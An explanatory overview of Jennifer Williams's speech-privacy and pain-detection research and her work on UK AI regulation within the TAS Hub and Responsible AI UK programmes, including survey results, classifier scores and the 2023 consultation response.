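# Jennifer Williams's work in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub and Responsible AI UK

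## Jennifer Williams and the two research programmes

Jennifer Williams is a speech technology researcher at the University of Southampton. She studies how far people can trust systems that record, analyse or generate human speech, and how to make those systems private and secure. Since 2022 she has led projects in two British research programmes funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research. The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) coordinated research on machines and software that act with little human control. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which began in 2023 while the Hub was still running, funds and connects research on the responsible design, use and regulation of AI.

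Williams came to speech technology through linguistics. The University of Southampton's 2022 profile of her lists a bachelor's degree in applied linguistics from Portland State University (2009) and a master's in computational linguistics from Georgetown (2012). She then spent five years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, building quick prototypes of text and speech tools. At Edinburgh, she completed a research master's in data science in 2018 and a doctorate in 2021. Southampton first employed her as a research fellow on a project about energy use in buildings, where one of her interests was detecting from sound alone whether a room is occupied. She is now a lecturer at Southampton.

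Williams (2025) listed her other posts in *AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems*, slides for a meeting at the Royal Society. She was advising the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and handling engagement in southern England for the National Edge AI Hub. She had also chaired the security and privacy group of the International Speech Communication Association, the main scholarly society in her field.

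### Taking a voice apart

Her doctorate was on "speech signal disentanglement", an idea that helps explain most of her later work. A recording of someone talking contains the words, the speaker's particular voice, the mood and pace of the delivery, and the echo of the room. People tell these apart without trying, but a computer receives them mixed together in one long stream of numbers.

Representation learning means training a neural network to turn that stream into shorter lists of numbers that keep what matters. In disentanglement, one list should represent the words and another the speaker, with as little overlap as possible. To check this, a researcher can train a second program to guess the speaker from the list for the words. If it guesses well, that list still contains information about the speaker.

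Because the two lists are separate, either can be changed without changing the other. Voice conversion combines the original words with a different person's speaker list and rebuilds the audio, so the same sentence comes out in a different voice. This is also one way to do voice cloning, which uses recordings of a particular person to generate new speech that sounds like them. Voice anonymisation uses a speaker list that matches nobody, so the words remain usable but the speaker should no longer be identifiable.

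Speaker verification software checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be, so a good voice clone can fool it. Anti-spoofing systems try to detect fake speech by looking for traces that the synthesis process leaves in the sound. Those traces are faint compared with the words and the voice, so a detector that learns from raw recordings may memorise the speakers in its training set instead. Removing information about the speaker and the words should, in principle, leave the detector with less irrelevant information.

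Williams demonstrated several uses for the technique in her doctoral work, including speech synthesis, voice conversion, anti-spoofing, privacy and judging how natural artificial speech sounds, according to her current University of Southampton staff profile. The same technique can therefore help to produce an audio deepfake (synthetic or altered speech that passes for a real recording of someone), detect one, or hide a speaker's identity from people who might make one.

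### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

UKRI put £33 million into the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, and one of its research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, managed it. According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020), £12 million of the total was for the Hub at the centre of the programme, which Southampton led with King's College London and the University of Nottingham. The Hub's director was Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton. More than 60 outside partners signed up, including the BBC, Boeing and Microsoft Research. Work started in September 2020, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*.

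The programme's definition of autonomous systems covered automated software and "smart" devices as well as driverless cars and drones, so it included voice assistants.

Around the Hub sat six larger research projects, which the programme called nodes. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* gives their subjects and homes:

- functionality, at Bristol
- governance and regulation, at Edinburgh
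- resilience, at York
- trust, at Heriot-Watt
- verifiability, at Leicester
- security, at Lancaster

The original plan was for seven. In 2021, UKRI opened a separate call for research to run alongside the programme, covering moral responsibility and legal liability for what autonomous systems do (UKRI, 2021). This call may have replaced the seventh.

Williams's work belongs to neither the nodes nor the Hub's central staff. The Hub also gave small grants to teams that crossed disciplines, and her projects were of this sort. They could be very small. Eike Schneiders, a computer scientist who worked on the Hub, gives some sums on his own website: Schneiders, in *Selected projects*, puts the grant for TAME Pain, a study of pain in the voice on which he and Williams worked, at £18,149.50. That is about a twentieth of one per cent of the programme's budget. A grant of that size pays for a pilot,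 and Schneiders does describe the aim as a proof of concept. (He also lists the Hub itself at £14.07 million, somewhat above the £12 million of the announcement.)

Williams led the audio project, which ran for one year from August 2022, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Co-Design of Context-Aware Trustworthy Audio Capture*. The project introduced the term "autonomous audio system" for any device or service that captures and processes sound, such as a smart watch, a voice assistant or a car that listens for commands. Such a device captures its owner's voice and also those of bystanders, such as visitors, children and passers-by, who did not choose to use it.

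In March 2024 the programme presented its work at a two-day event in London. The event booklet, TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), lists Williams as a speaker in the session on governance and regulation, alongside an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and an officer from the Military Aviation Authority. The audio project had a stand. Ramchurn still called the work on show "early results".

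### Responsible AI UK

RAi UK is larger and has a wider subject. In June 2023 UKRI announced a £31 million award to a consortium led by Ramchurn (*£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*). RAi UK gives its start date as 1 May 2023. Its first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), gives the total as £35 million. The two figures are compatible because UKRI committed another £4 million in May 2024 (*£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*).

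Sources differ on how long the programme will last. UKRI described it in 2024 as a four-year programme, which would end it in spring 2027. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* calls it a five-year one. The longer figure fits the grants better, because UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* required the largest projects to begin by 1 May 2024 and let them run for up to 48 months, so some could continue into 2028. RAi UK was still active on 20 November 2026, when its homepage was advertising a meeting of all its projects for January 2027 and an awards event for that March.

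The consortium covers all four UK nations and involves eight universities. It distributes most of its research money through several kinds of grant. The three original "keystone" projects received about £3.5 million each, for work on AI in law enforcement, on the limits of large language models in medicine and law, and on ways for people without technical training to audit AI systems. Smaller streams fund projects that put existing research to use and collaborations with research organisations abroad. The international stream includes Williams's project, a partnership with American and Australian researchers on AI in safety-critical systems (systems whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage).

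Much of the leadership carried over from the Hub. Ramchurn, who had directed the Hub, became chief executive of RAi UK. Joel Fischer of Nottingham, the Hub's research director, became RAi UK's first chair of research, and Kate Devlin of King's, who ran the Hub's advocacy and engagement, took a similar post. At least one collaboration also continued from the Hub. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists among its projects a partnership between the TAS Hub and Good Systems, a research programme in Texas. The Hub had started with robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems, while RAi UK took on AI in general, just as generative models were spreading into offices and schools.

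### What the programmes asked of researchers

Both programmes emphasised responsible research and innovation (RRI), the practice of examining a project's likely effects, and involving those affected, while the research is under way. RRI is meant to catch problems while the team can still change the project, whereas an ethics committee usually reviews a proposal before work starts and an evaluation covers the results afterwards. The Hub gave RRI a session and a stand at the 2024 showcase. On its RAi UK project page, one of the keystone teams credits the Hub with inspiring its own approach.

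A common way of doing RRI is the AREA framework, which stands for anticipate, reflect, engage, act. Anticipating means working out what could follow from the research, including unintended uses. Reflecting means questioning the team's own motives and assumptions. Engaging means discussing those questions with people outside the team, and acting means changing the work in response. For example, a team building a tool that disguises voices might anticipate that a fraudster could use it, and notice on reflection that it had assumed everyone wants the same features hidden. The team might learn otherwise from patients or call-centre staff, and would then change what the software removes.

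In *AI Regulation Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from June 2025, Williams describes using AREA in her international partnership. She found that technology developers, particularly in universities, often did not know where their foundational research might end up, and that the framework helped to get them talking about it. She says the main difficulty was reaching people beyond those already coming to the project's workshops, so the team held one-to-one interviews and visited institutions in all three countries. Williams led the project she describes, so her post is better evidence of what the team did than of how much difference the framework made.

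Co-design goes further than consultation because the people who will use a system, or live with it, help to shape it. For this, the audio project used a listening survey in which members of the public chose how to alter recordings for different imagined situations. Choosing alterations is a narrower task than helping to design a device, but it lets people work with actual sound rather than answer abstract questions about privacy.

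RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that draws on the Hub's experience, cites the Hub's projects as a demonstration that working with domain experts produces more trustworthy and usable systems. It also calls for more evaluation of how co-design affects trustworthiness, and acknowledges that meaningful co-production is still the exception. The claim about domain experts seems to reflect the considered experience of people who ran such projects, which is some evidence for it but is not a measured comparison.

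Practice is also patchy across UKRI's wider portfolio. In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects related to AI and found that concerns such as privacy, transparency and fairness were becoming more visible but remained unevenly embedded. As a remedy, they propose starting from anticipation, reflexivity, inclusivity and responsiveness, which is nearly the same as AREA, and adding transparency and equitability.

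### Williams's projects and her part in them

Williams's role is better documented for some projects than for others. The University of Southampton's *TAS Hub Agile* page names her as lead researcher on the audio project, and the host of TAS Hub's *Living With AI Podcast* introduced her as the project's leader. RAi UK's *AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems* lists her as project lead for the international partnership.

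Her staff profile, the main source for the rest of her TAS Hub work, lists her as leading projects on voice anonymisation, AI regulation and "speech paralinguistics for medical applications". Paralinguistics is the study of everything in speech apart from the words, such as strain or hesitation, so the medical project is evidently TAME Pain. A 2024 OECD conference biography gives almost the same list, but speakers tend to supply their own biographies, so it adds little independent support. The research group Citizen-Centric AI Systems describes her role more cautiously, as principal investigator on some Hub teams and co-principal investigator on others, which means she shared the lead on at least one project. Schneiders's description of himself as co-principal investigator suggests that TAME Pain was one she shared.

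In the table, "profile only" marks a leading role that rests on the staff profile and the similar conference biography.

| Project | Programme | Williams's role | Partners | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Design of Context-Aware Trustworthy Audio Capture | TAS Hub | Led | University of Nottingham; Shuo Zhang (Tufts University) | One year from August 2022 |
| TAME Pain | TAS Hub | Led, probably jointly (profile only) | Eike Schneiders, co-principal investigator | Under way by 2023 |
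| Voice anonymisation | TAS Hub | Led (profile only) | – | By 2024 |
| Response to the UK government's AI regulation proposals | TAS Hub | Led (profile only) | A group of contributors | 2023 |
| AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems | RAi UK | Led | Peng Wei (George Washington University); Zena Assaad (Australian National University) | 1 March 2024 to 31 July 2025 |

The information on Zhang's part in the audio project comes from Tufts University's *New publication on trustworthy AI* (2025). The partnership's end date is the official one, but in her March 2025 slides Williams expected it to finish late that year.

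Outside both programmes, Williams joined Citizen-Centric AI Systems, the group behind the energy research, as a research fellow and later became an academic collaborator. She is also one of the lead researchers in the University of Southampton's *National Edge AI Hub for Real Data*, a separate project on AI that runs on or near the device collecting the data.

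## Speech projects at the TAS Hub: public trust and the assessment of pain

Williams and her colleagues have published detailed results from two of her TAS Hub projects. In the audio capture project, they asked members of the public how they feel about devices that record them. In TAME Pain, they tested whether software can detect pain from a person's voice.

### A survey about being recorded

The audio capture team first tried out its survey on 45 people in the UK. Williams, Azim and colleagues (2023), in *Socio-Technical Trust for Multi-Modal Hearing Assistive Technology*, recruited them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in paid studies, with a balance of men and women. The participants read a series of statements and marked how far they agreed with each on a five-point scale. The authors then merged the five points into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". These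 are the answers on rights, rounded to whole percentages:

| Statement (paraphrased) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| My voice is part of my identity | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| I reveal personal information when I speak | 70 | 16 | 14 |
| Anyone may record my voice without my permission | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| I want to know if someone has used my voice, and why | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| I am not sure if someone has used my voice | 75 | 16 | 9 |
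| I read privacy policies carefully before agreeing | 34 | 5 | 61 |
| Audio technology has harmed me, e.g. by identity theft | 0 | 9 | 91 |

Nobody reported harm, but three-quarters did not know whether someone had used their voice, so some could have been harmed without knowing. Most also admitted not reading the policies meant to inform them of such use.

The percentages only work out as fractions of 44, so one person's answers seem to be missing. Even in a random sample of that size, a figure of about two-thirds would have a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. This sample was not random, because people on Prolific have chosen to join and are already comfortable filling in forms online. For a survey about AI in late 2024, the British research organisation NatCen used a panel recruited from random samples of the public and interviewed some people by telephone, which can reach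 people who would never join a survey website. The Prolific pilot was good enough to test the questions and find opinions worth asking about, but it cannot show how common those opinions are in the UK.

The team went on to run a larger survey. In September 2023 Williams said in *AI & Audio*, an episode of the TAS Hub's Living With AI Podcast, that the project was wrapping up and the survey had gone to the general public, technology makers and artists who work with sound. According to Tufts University, a later journal article, *Public Perceptions of Speech Technology Trust in the United Kingdom*, extended the 2023 paper and summarised the project's findings. All the percentages given here come from the pilot.

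It is less clear whether the planned listening task, which involved altered recordings, ever took place. The Tufts University notice describes the team as administering it, but its wording is nearly the same as Horizon Digital Economy Research's description of the original plan. The 2023 paper describes only written statements and scenarios, not altered audio. The listening task matters because someone who says privacy is important may still choose the clearer, less private recording after hearing both.

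### Seven obstacles for hearing technology

The 2023 paper is mainly about hearing aids that combine microphones with cameras. A camera allows the device to amplify whoever the wearer is looking at, or to use lip movements to work out words in a noisy room. Williams and colleagues list seven problems that could stop people from trusting or using these devices:

1. Social acceptance: some people see a hearing aid as a sign of old age or weakness, so wearers often want one that nobody will notice.
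2. Combining technologies: different companies may make the parts that clean up speech, locate sounds and process images, and all of them have to stay synchronised.
3. Cost and battery life: every extra sensor uses power, and a high price excludes people who would benefit.
4. Non-compliance, the medical term for patients not following a treatment: the paper cites research in which most adults aged 55 to 74 refused to wear their hearing aids, for reasons that include poor sound and trouble with fitting.
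5. Differing preferences: in front of the same television programme, one person turns up the volume, another reads captions and a third follows a sign language interpreter.
6. Explainability: wearers need to understand why the device amplified one voice and suppressed another.
7. Privacy and security: the device records people nearby who never agreed to it, and attackers may be able to steal what it stores.

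For the privacy problem, the authors draw on European data protection advice on smart glasses. Makers should collect only the data they need, assess the risks beforehand and build protections into the design. They should also inform non-users as well as users, let people have their data removed, and tell them about security flaws. Informing non-users is the hardest of these, because a wearer who wants a device that nobody notices cannot easily warn everyone in the room about it.

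### A hearing aid that takes notes

One of the survey's imagined scenarios is about Jane, who is almost completely deaf. Her hearing aid can amplify particular voices within five to ten metres, and it transcribes conversations so she can read them later on her phone.

Suppose Jane wears it to lunch with colleagues. A traditional hearing aid may amplify the clatter of the restaurant along with the voices, but this one lets her follow what people are saying. Afterwards she has a written record of what her colleagues said, and perhaps of a conversation at the next table.

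Of the people in the pilot who answered, 91% thought that Jane might overhear something not meant for her, and 73% wanted the device to enhance their voice only when they were speaking with her. Two-thirds worried that the device would transcribe their words incorrectly. While 45% were uncomfortable with a transcript made without their permission, 41% were not.

Even so, 66% agreed that Jane has a right to use the device whatever they think about their own privacy, and 64% said they have a right to know when an AI device, even an assistive one, is amplifying their voice. At least 13 of the 44 people must have agreed with both statements, since the two percentages add up to more than 100%. The overlap is larger in a second scenario, about a blind woman named Nancy whose device describes her surroundings aloud. At least half of the group thought both that Nancy may use it in public and private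 and that they have a right to know it is describing them. The two views are compatible only if someone tells bystanders what the device is doing.

The reason for the recording also affects how people feel about it. Williams said on the Living With AI Podcast that early results showed people were very concerned about being recorded as passive bystanders, but less apprehensive when they knew the device was medical. The pilot figures fit this, since 64% rejected the idea that anyone may record them without permission, but only 45% objected to Jane's transcript. However, the two questions use different wording, and the pilot paper has no version of the scenario in which someone with normal hearing wears the same device. To measure how much the medical purpose reduces unease, the team would need to show that version to half of the participants and compare the answers.

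To reassure her colleagues, then, Jane has to tell them that the device is a hearing aid. She also has to tell the strangers at the next table, though she may prefer to keep her health private from them. Williams said on the podcast that a duty to declare a medical device would violate the wearer's privacy. A small light that only means "recording" would keep Jane's deafness private, but it would not show that the device is a hearing aid, which is what puts people at ease. Bystanders cannot judge by appearance either, because some people with hearing loss now use ordinary Apple earbuds as hearing aids.

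Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has proposed signs, spoken announcements or lights for body-worn cameras. Williams and colleagues consider these insufficient in public places. They also mention devices that prompt the wearer to stop recording in sensitive places such as hospitals, and devices that mask parts of a recording by default. For example, Jane's hearing aid could amplify everyone but keep a transcript only of the people talking with her. If the software could reliably identify who was in the conversation, this would meet one of the main objections without requiring her to explain the recording to everyone in the restaurant.

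Imagined scenarios are useful here because they let people consider devices that are not yet on sale. But the participants knew from the start that Jane was deaf and exactly what her device did, which a real bystander would not. They also did not have to talk in front of it. Williams mentioned evidence that people speak a little differently when they know they are being recorded or transcribed, and a written questionnaire cannot detect that. The paper also does not report how many participants were deaf or blind, so its results reveal little about how people like Jane and Nancy would see the same situations.

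### Recording pain in the laboratory

TAME Pain arose from the difficulty some patients have in telling a doctor how much pain they are in, for example after a stroke or because of autism or a learning disability. Doctors and nurses often rely on the patient's face and manner instead, but in a telephone consultation they have only the voice. Williams, Schneiders and Arya Farahi of the University of Texas at Austin were joint principal investigators.

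To record speech at known levels of pain, the team used the cold pressor task, a common method in psychology. A volunteer puts one hand in water at 0 to 4°C for up to three minutes and can take it out at any time. For comparison, the volunteer does the same in warm water, at 34 to 37°C. Everyone did both with each hand, in varying order. A pump kept the water moving, because a still hand warms the water around it.

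Meanwhile, the volunteers read Harvard sentences from a screen. These are short standard sentences, unrelated to pain and chosen for their balance of speech sounds. The sixth item, and every fifth one after that, prompted the volunteers to rate their pain aloud from 1 to 10. The researchers assigned each rating to the sentences just before it. Pain in cold water can change quickly, so the rating is probably slightly too high or too low for some sentences.

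The team carried out the experiment twice. The British group consisted of 15 psychology students, 12 of them women. The Texas group consisted of 51 people (26 women, 22 men and 3 non-binary people) with an average age of 21. In *TAME Pain*, Dao, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) released the Texas recordings on PhysioNet, an online library of medical research data. The 7,044 recordings last about 311 minutes in total, and all but five have a pain rating.

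The same team calls the collection the largest of its kind (Dao, Schneiders and colleagues, 2025, *TAME Pain data release*). That appears to refer to the number of recordings, because an earlier cold-water study had more speakers (80) but only 844 recordings (Alhudhaif, 2025, *Pain Level Classification from Speech Using GRU-Mixer Architecture with Log-Mel Spectrogram Features*).

Most of the pain was mild. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), which used the recordings to test language models, reports that 46.9% of them were at the lowest pain level. One team member did most of the labelling and could see both the pain ratings and the water condition, which could have influenced the notes on breaths and speech errors. However, the dataset marks noise and mistakes for each file, and Dao and colleagues rate 4,658 of the recordings as virtually free of them.

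PhysioNet gives the files only to registered users who sign a data use agreement. The release lists both the TAS Hub and RAi UK among its funders, so the work continued across the two programmes. It also discloses that Williams worked part-time for the company MyVoice AI until February 2024 and is a lead inventor on two of its pending patents, which concern identifying people by voice rather than pain.

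### Predicting pain from the voice

The first published predictions used only the 15 British students. In *Predicting Acute Pain Levels Implicitly from Vocal Features*, Williams, Schneiders and colleagues (2024) began with 1,947 recordings and removed noisy, very short and unlabelled ones, leaving 1,690. They counted ratings of 1 to 3 as no pain and 4 to 10 as pain. For a harder test with three categories, they called 1 to 3 mild, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 to 10 severe.

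Software measured 6,373 properties of each recording, such as how its energy is spread between high and low frequencies and how much that varies during the sentence. Because many of these properties overlap, the team used principal component analysis, which combines related measurements, to reduce them to 45. It trained three kinds of classifier on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The classifiers were a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the categories; logistic regression, which weights each measurement and adds up the results; and a neural network, which can learn more complicated combinations.

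The scores below are micro-averaged F1. When each recording has exactly one correct label, that equals the percentage the classifier gets right.

| Classifier | Pain or no pain, all speakers | Pain or no pain, women only | Three levels, all speakers | Three levels, women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 73.8 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| Logistic regression | 70.6 | 72.1 | 62.9 | 69.6 |
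| Neural network | 72.8 | 78.3 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Random guessing is a weak baseline. In the Texas recordings, a program that always answered "mild" would score at least 46.9% on the three-level test. If the British ratings are also skewed toward mild, the classifiers' real advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

A more serious problem is that the team divided the data by recording and not by speaker, so the same students could appear in both training and testing. If one student hardly ever gave a rating above 3, a classifier that recognises her voice can predict "no pain" and usually be correct. Williams and colleagues checked for this by testing the classifiers on speakers who were not in the training data, and found that they did not generalise well. They give no score for that test, although it is the most important one for a tool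 meant for an emergency department, where most patients are new.

Some later work on the Texas recordings has the same problem. Alhudhaif trained a neural network that scored 83.86% on pain versus no pain and up to 75.36% on pain intensity. Alhudhaif says in the abstract that the training and test data came from different speakers, but the account of the experiment includes only an 80/20 split of the data. Alhudhaif also chose the final version of the network by its accuracy on the test data, which tends to produce a higher score than the network would get on new recordings.

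Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, ran a stricter test. They set aside 10 of the 51 speakers for testing and used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate for each category so that always giving the same answer scores no better than chance. A classifier using 88 acoustic measurements scored 65.7% for pain or no pain and 47.1% for the three levels. The best result for pain or no pain, 74.1%, came from a small classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts sound. Pain therefore seems to change the voice in ways that carry over from one person to another, mainly in loudness, pitch and the balance of frequencies, though the best classifier was still wrong about one time in four.

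The classifier that used the 88 measurements also had an advantage because Li and colleagues adjusted the measurements to each speaker's own average, which requires other recordings of the same person. A clinic might have these recordings for a regular patient, but an ambulance service taking a first call would not. Williams and colleagues had already suggested personalising pain assessment.

Li and colleagues also tested seven audio language models without any special training, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-realtime. On the neutral sentences, all seven did no better than chance. When the speakers said their pain rating aloud, the same models scored between 87.5% and 99.7%. A medical assistant built on one of them could therefore miss pain in the patients TAME Pain was meant to help, who cannot put their pain into words. It could also report pain that is not there, as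 gpt-realtime did for 85% of the neutral recordings made without pain.

### From volunteers to patients

Cold water causes pain safely and repeatably, but this pain differs from that of a broken hip or recent surgery. The volunteers knew that the pain was harmless and that they could stop it by lifting a hand. They had not taken strong painkillers and had no illness to worry about, and both painkillers and worry can affect how someone speaks. The software may also have learned to recognise the effects of cold or surprise, which accompanied the pain.

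The safety rules for the experiment also excluded many of the people it was meant to help. Volunteers had to be between 18 and 35 and could not have a neurological disorder, which ruled out most stroke patients. They also had to read sentences aloud fluently. Someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke, or who hardly speaks at all, may express pain quite differently. When a patient cannot give a rating, researchers have no simple way to check whether the software is correct.

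Studies of voice and pain vary widely. *Leveraging voice biomarkers to quantify chronic pain*, a 2026 review, found accuracies often between 60% and 85% and called for standard measures to make studies comparable. The TAME Pain team also planned a second phase to assess how far medical professionals trusted the software's classifications when given them alongside the recordings. This would be closer to real use, although doctors can trust a tool that is wrong.

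If the software becomes reliable, ordinary recordings of speech will reveal information about health. An insurer could look for signs of pain in a customer's phone call, or an employer in a recorded meeting, without asking any medical questions. Jane's hearing aid could look for the same signs in everyone at lunch. European data protection law gives health data extra protection, but the speaker may not know that the recording contains any. Disguising the voice might not help, since software can change who seems to be speaking without removing the signs of pain.

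Williams and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that someone could use pain detection for torture or abuse. They used the AREA framework to decide whether to do the research, and they offered other researchers only anonymised acoustic measurements from the British students. The Texas volunteers agreed in writing to have their data shared publicly. PhysioNet's agreement limits what people may do with those recordings, but it cannot stop anyone from using the published method on their own recordings.

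## Work on AI regulation: the 2023 consultation response and the three-country partnership

PhysioNet's agreement binds only the people who sign it, so rules for everyone else have to come from the law and regulators. Williams has worked on AI regulation in both programmes. In 2023 she and 13 others wrote the TAS Hub's response to the UK government's plans for regulating AI. In 2024 she began leading the RAi UK partnership on AI in safety-critical systems.

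### The response to the 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the government published a white paper, or policy proposal, that favoured regulating AI without a new AI law or regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, would each apply five principles in their own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and get redress. The public had until 21 June to comment.

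Krook, Downer and colleagues wrote *AI regulation* (2023) in reply to the consultation on behalf of the Hub. The group came from six universities and included lawyers, engineers, sociologists, ethicists and a registered nurse. Nobody recorded who wrote which answer, so the positions can be attributed only to the group, not to Williams in particular. Her staff profile lists her as leading TAS Hub work on AI regulation, but the first name on the response is Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at Southampton, and the contacts are Krook and John Downer of Bristol. She may have led a wider project that included the response.

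The government had asked whether organisations should have to make it clear when they use AI. The group thought that when a decision affects someone's life or livelihood, that person should also get the reasons for it, including which facts about them the software took into account.

One of the group's examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients demands for money they did not owe. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and compared it with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half. Her average is A$500 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she failed to report A$500 for each fortnight in which she earned nothing. Telling her that a computer made the decision would not help much, but she could see the mistake immediately if the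 letter showed the A$500 figure.

Giving reasons for a decision does not expose every kind of error. In Rotterdam, an algorithm for choosing whom to investigate for welfare fraud was biased against people who did not speak Dutch. A resident could not have discovered this bias from one letter, because it shows only when someone compares many cases. Accenture, which built the system, had said that it aimed to uphold equality. The group concludes that companies' commitments to ethical principles are not enough without audits. It also cites Hub research in which explanations could make people perform worse when their levels of expertise varied, so a long technical explanation might be no better than none.

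### Redress without going to court

Someone harmed by AI often has to rely on data protection rights, which means finding out what happened and then pursuing a complaint or legal claim. Krook and colleagues consider this a poor remedy for people with little money or power. A job applicant may not know that software rejected her, and an employee may be afraid to challenge an employer. The group wanted continuous monitoring and independent AI assurance to find such problems, so that less would depend on individuals. Williams's pilot survey gives their argument some support, since people who do not know whether anyone has used their voice cannot complain about it.

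The group also proposed a central reporting scheme like the Yellow Card, which Britain's medicines regulator uses to collect reports of side effects and faulty medical devices. Patients and doctors can report suspected problems without proof. One report of a rash after taking a pill means little, but 200 similar reports may lead the regulator to investigate.

Suppose ten people who have had strokes separately report that a bank's AI telephone system no longer recognises their voices. The bank might treat each case as a one-off, but a central body could see the pattern. A central reporting scheme would still miss harms that nobody notices, so it could not replace monitoring. The group said that the government or an independent organisation could run the scheme, but did not explain who would have the power to make a company such as the bank fix its system.

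For cases where it is unclear who is at fault, the group suggested compulsory insurance, compensation funds like the one for oil spills, or strict liability, which makes a company pay even if nobody can prove it was careless. It also wanted AI systems to keep records that would help investigators trace who was responsible.

### The argument over "light touch" rules

The longest answers concern foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and other companies adapt to many tasks. If an insurer adapts one to assess claims and the model wrongly rejects some, the insurer can blame the model, and the developer can reply that it never designed the model for insurance.

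The group wanted developers to show that a model was "safe enough" before releasing it. Developers would have to provide documents on the training data, the model's performance and its likely effects. Independent auditors would check whether the model had passed a set of standard tests. The group compared this to how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines before companies can sell them.

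The group chose the Digital Markets Unit, the part of Britain's competition regulator that deals with the power of the largest technology companies, to enforce the rules. This is a strange choice because judging whether a market is fair takes different skills from judging whether a model is safe. The technical passages are also weaker than the legal ones. The group treats "weak supervision" as a danger of training on unlabelled data, when it is a way of labelling data cheaply. It then recommends a commercial product to deal with this supposed danger, relying largely on the company's own material.

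The government wanted a "light touch" because it thought nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. In its official reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) argued that acting before it understood the risks would sacrifice benefits and make it harder to adapt to new dangers. It also thought the right rules depend on where people use a system. Speech recognition that mishears a song title is a nuisance, but a mishearing on a ship could be fatal, and a maritime regulator knows better than a general AI office which mistakes matter there.

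Krook and colleagues objected that each company could interpret loose principles to its own advantage. If the developer has few clear duties, companies further down the chain can also avoid responsibility. The group supported a legal duty on regulators to take account of the five principles, but it was not against flexibility and warned that the duty could make it harder for regulators to keep up with changes in AI.

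The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A government can require developers to test their models and hand over the results before it knows which results are acceptable, and those results would supply some of the evidence it lacks. The paperwork would still cost money, especially for small companies, and the group does not estimate how much.

Some of the proposals would also bring work to the group's own profession, so the group had an interest in making them, though academics may well be good at the work. It suggested that universities might be the most objective organisers of public engagement on AI regulation and that academics should teach ethics to developers, and it named one of its own members as already working on this.

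### What the government replied

DSIT received 409 written responses, or 359 after it removed duplicates and blanks. The table compares the group's main requests with the government's position in February 2024.

| Request | Government's position |
|---|---|
| Reasons for important automated decisions | Central government departments must publish information about their algorithmic tools; measures for others still under study |
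| Monitoring and assurance in place of individual claims | Existing regulators to clarify existing routes to redress; work on liability continuing |
| A central reporting scheme | No commitment in the reply to the questions that prompted the idea |
| Safety documentation before release | Voluntary for now; binding requirements for developers of the most capable models under consideration |
| More AI experts at regulators | £10 million for skills and tools |
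| Equality and medicines regulators to join the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | A separate steering committee of government and key regulators |

The government's position was closest to the group's on foundation models. DSIT acknowledged that its approach did not fairly hold developers of the most capable general-purpose systems to account and that every country would eventually need to legislate, but it declined to set a date.

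The money for regulators addressed a shortage of technical experts on AI, which regulators from several industries had repeatedly described at a workshop the Hub held on 22 May 2023, while the consultation was open. The group therefore argued that a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, would not work well without more recruitment. Regulators also told the government about the shortage themselves, so the Hub's response was at most one influence on the decision.

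That government lost power in July 2024. Its successor said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but had not done so by September 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions entirely by computer, but they must tell anyone affected by a significant decision and let them challenge it and have a human review it. This gives people part of what the group wanted, although what they are told may not include the full reasons for the decision.

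Other RAi UK researchers remained dissatisfied. In September 2025, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues told a parliamentary committee in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan provided no new way for people to challenge AI decisions and no outside body to protect human rights. Independent assurance was still at an early stage in 2026, when DSIT helped organise a forum at Imperial College London to sketch how such services might work (Ralton, in *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance*). Britain still appears to have no general AI law in late 2026. Apart from laws on particular uses, such as some deepfakes, it relies on existing regulators and their current powers.

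### Workshops in three countries

Williams's RAi UK partnership promised a toolkit to help regulators that don't have enough AI experts. Williams, Peng Wei and Zena Assaad planned to examine particular technologies in aerospace, shipping and communications, find where the rules or the technology fell short, and propose fixes. They held a workshop in each of the three countries.

The first was at George Washington University in September 2024, co-hosted by TRAILS, an American research institute on trustworthy AI. The four sessions covered trust, risk management, safety in aviation and shipping, and regulation in different countries. According to Williams's project page, the American view was that regulators need to learn both from the bottom up and from the top down.

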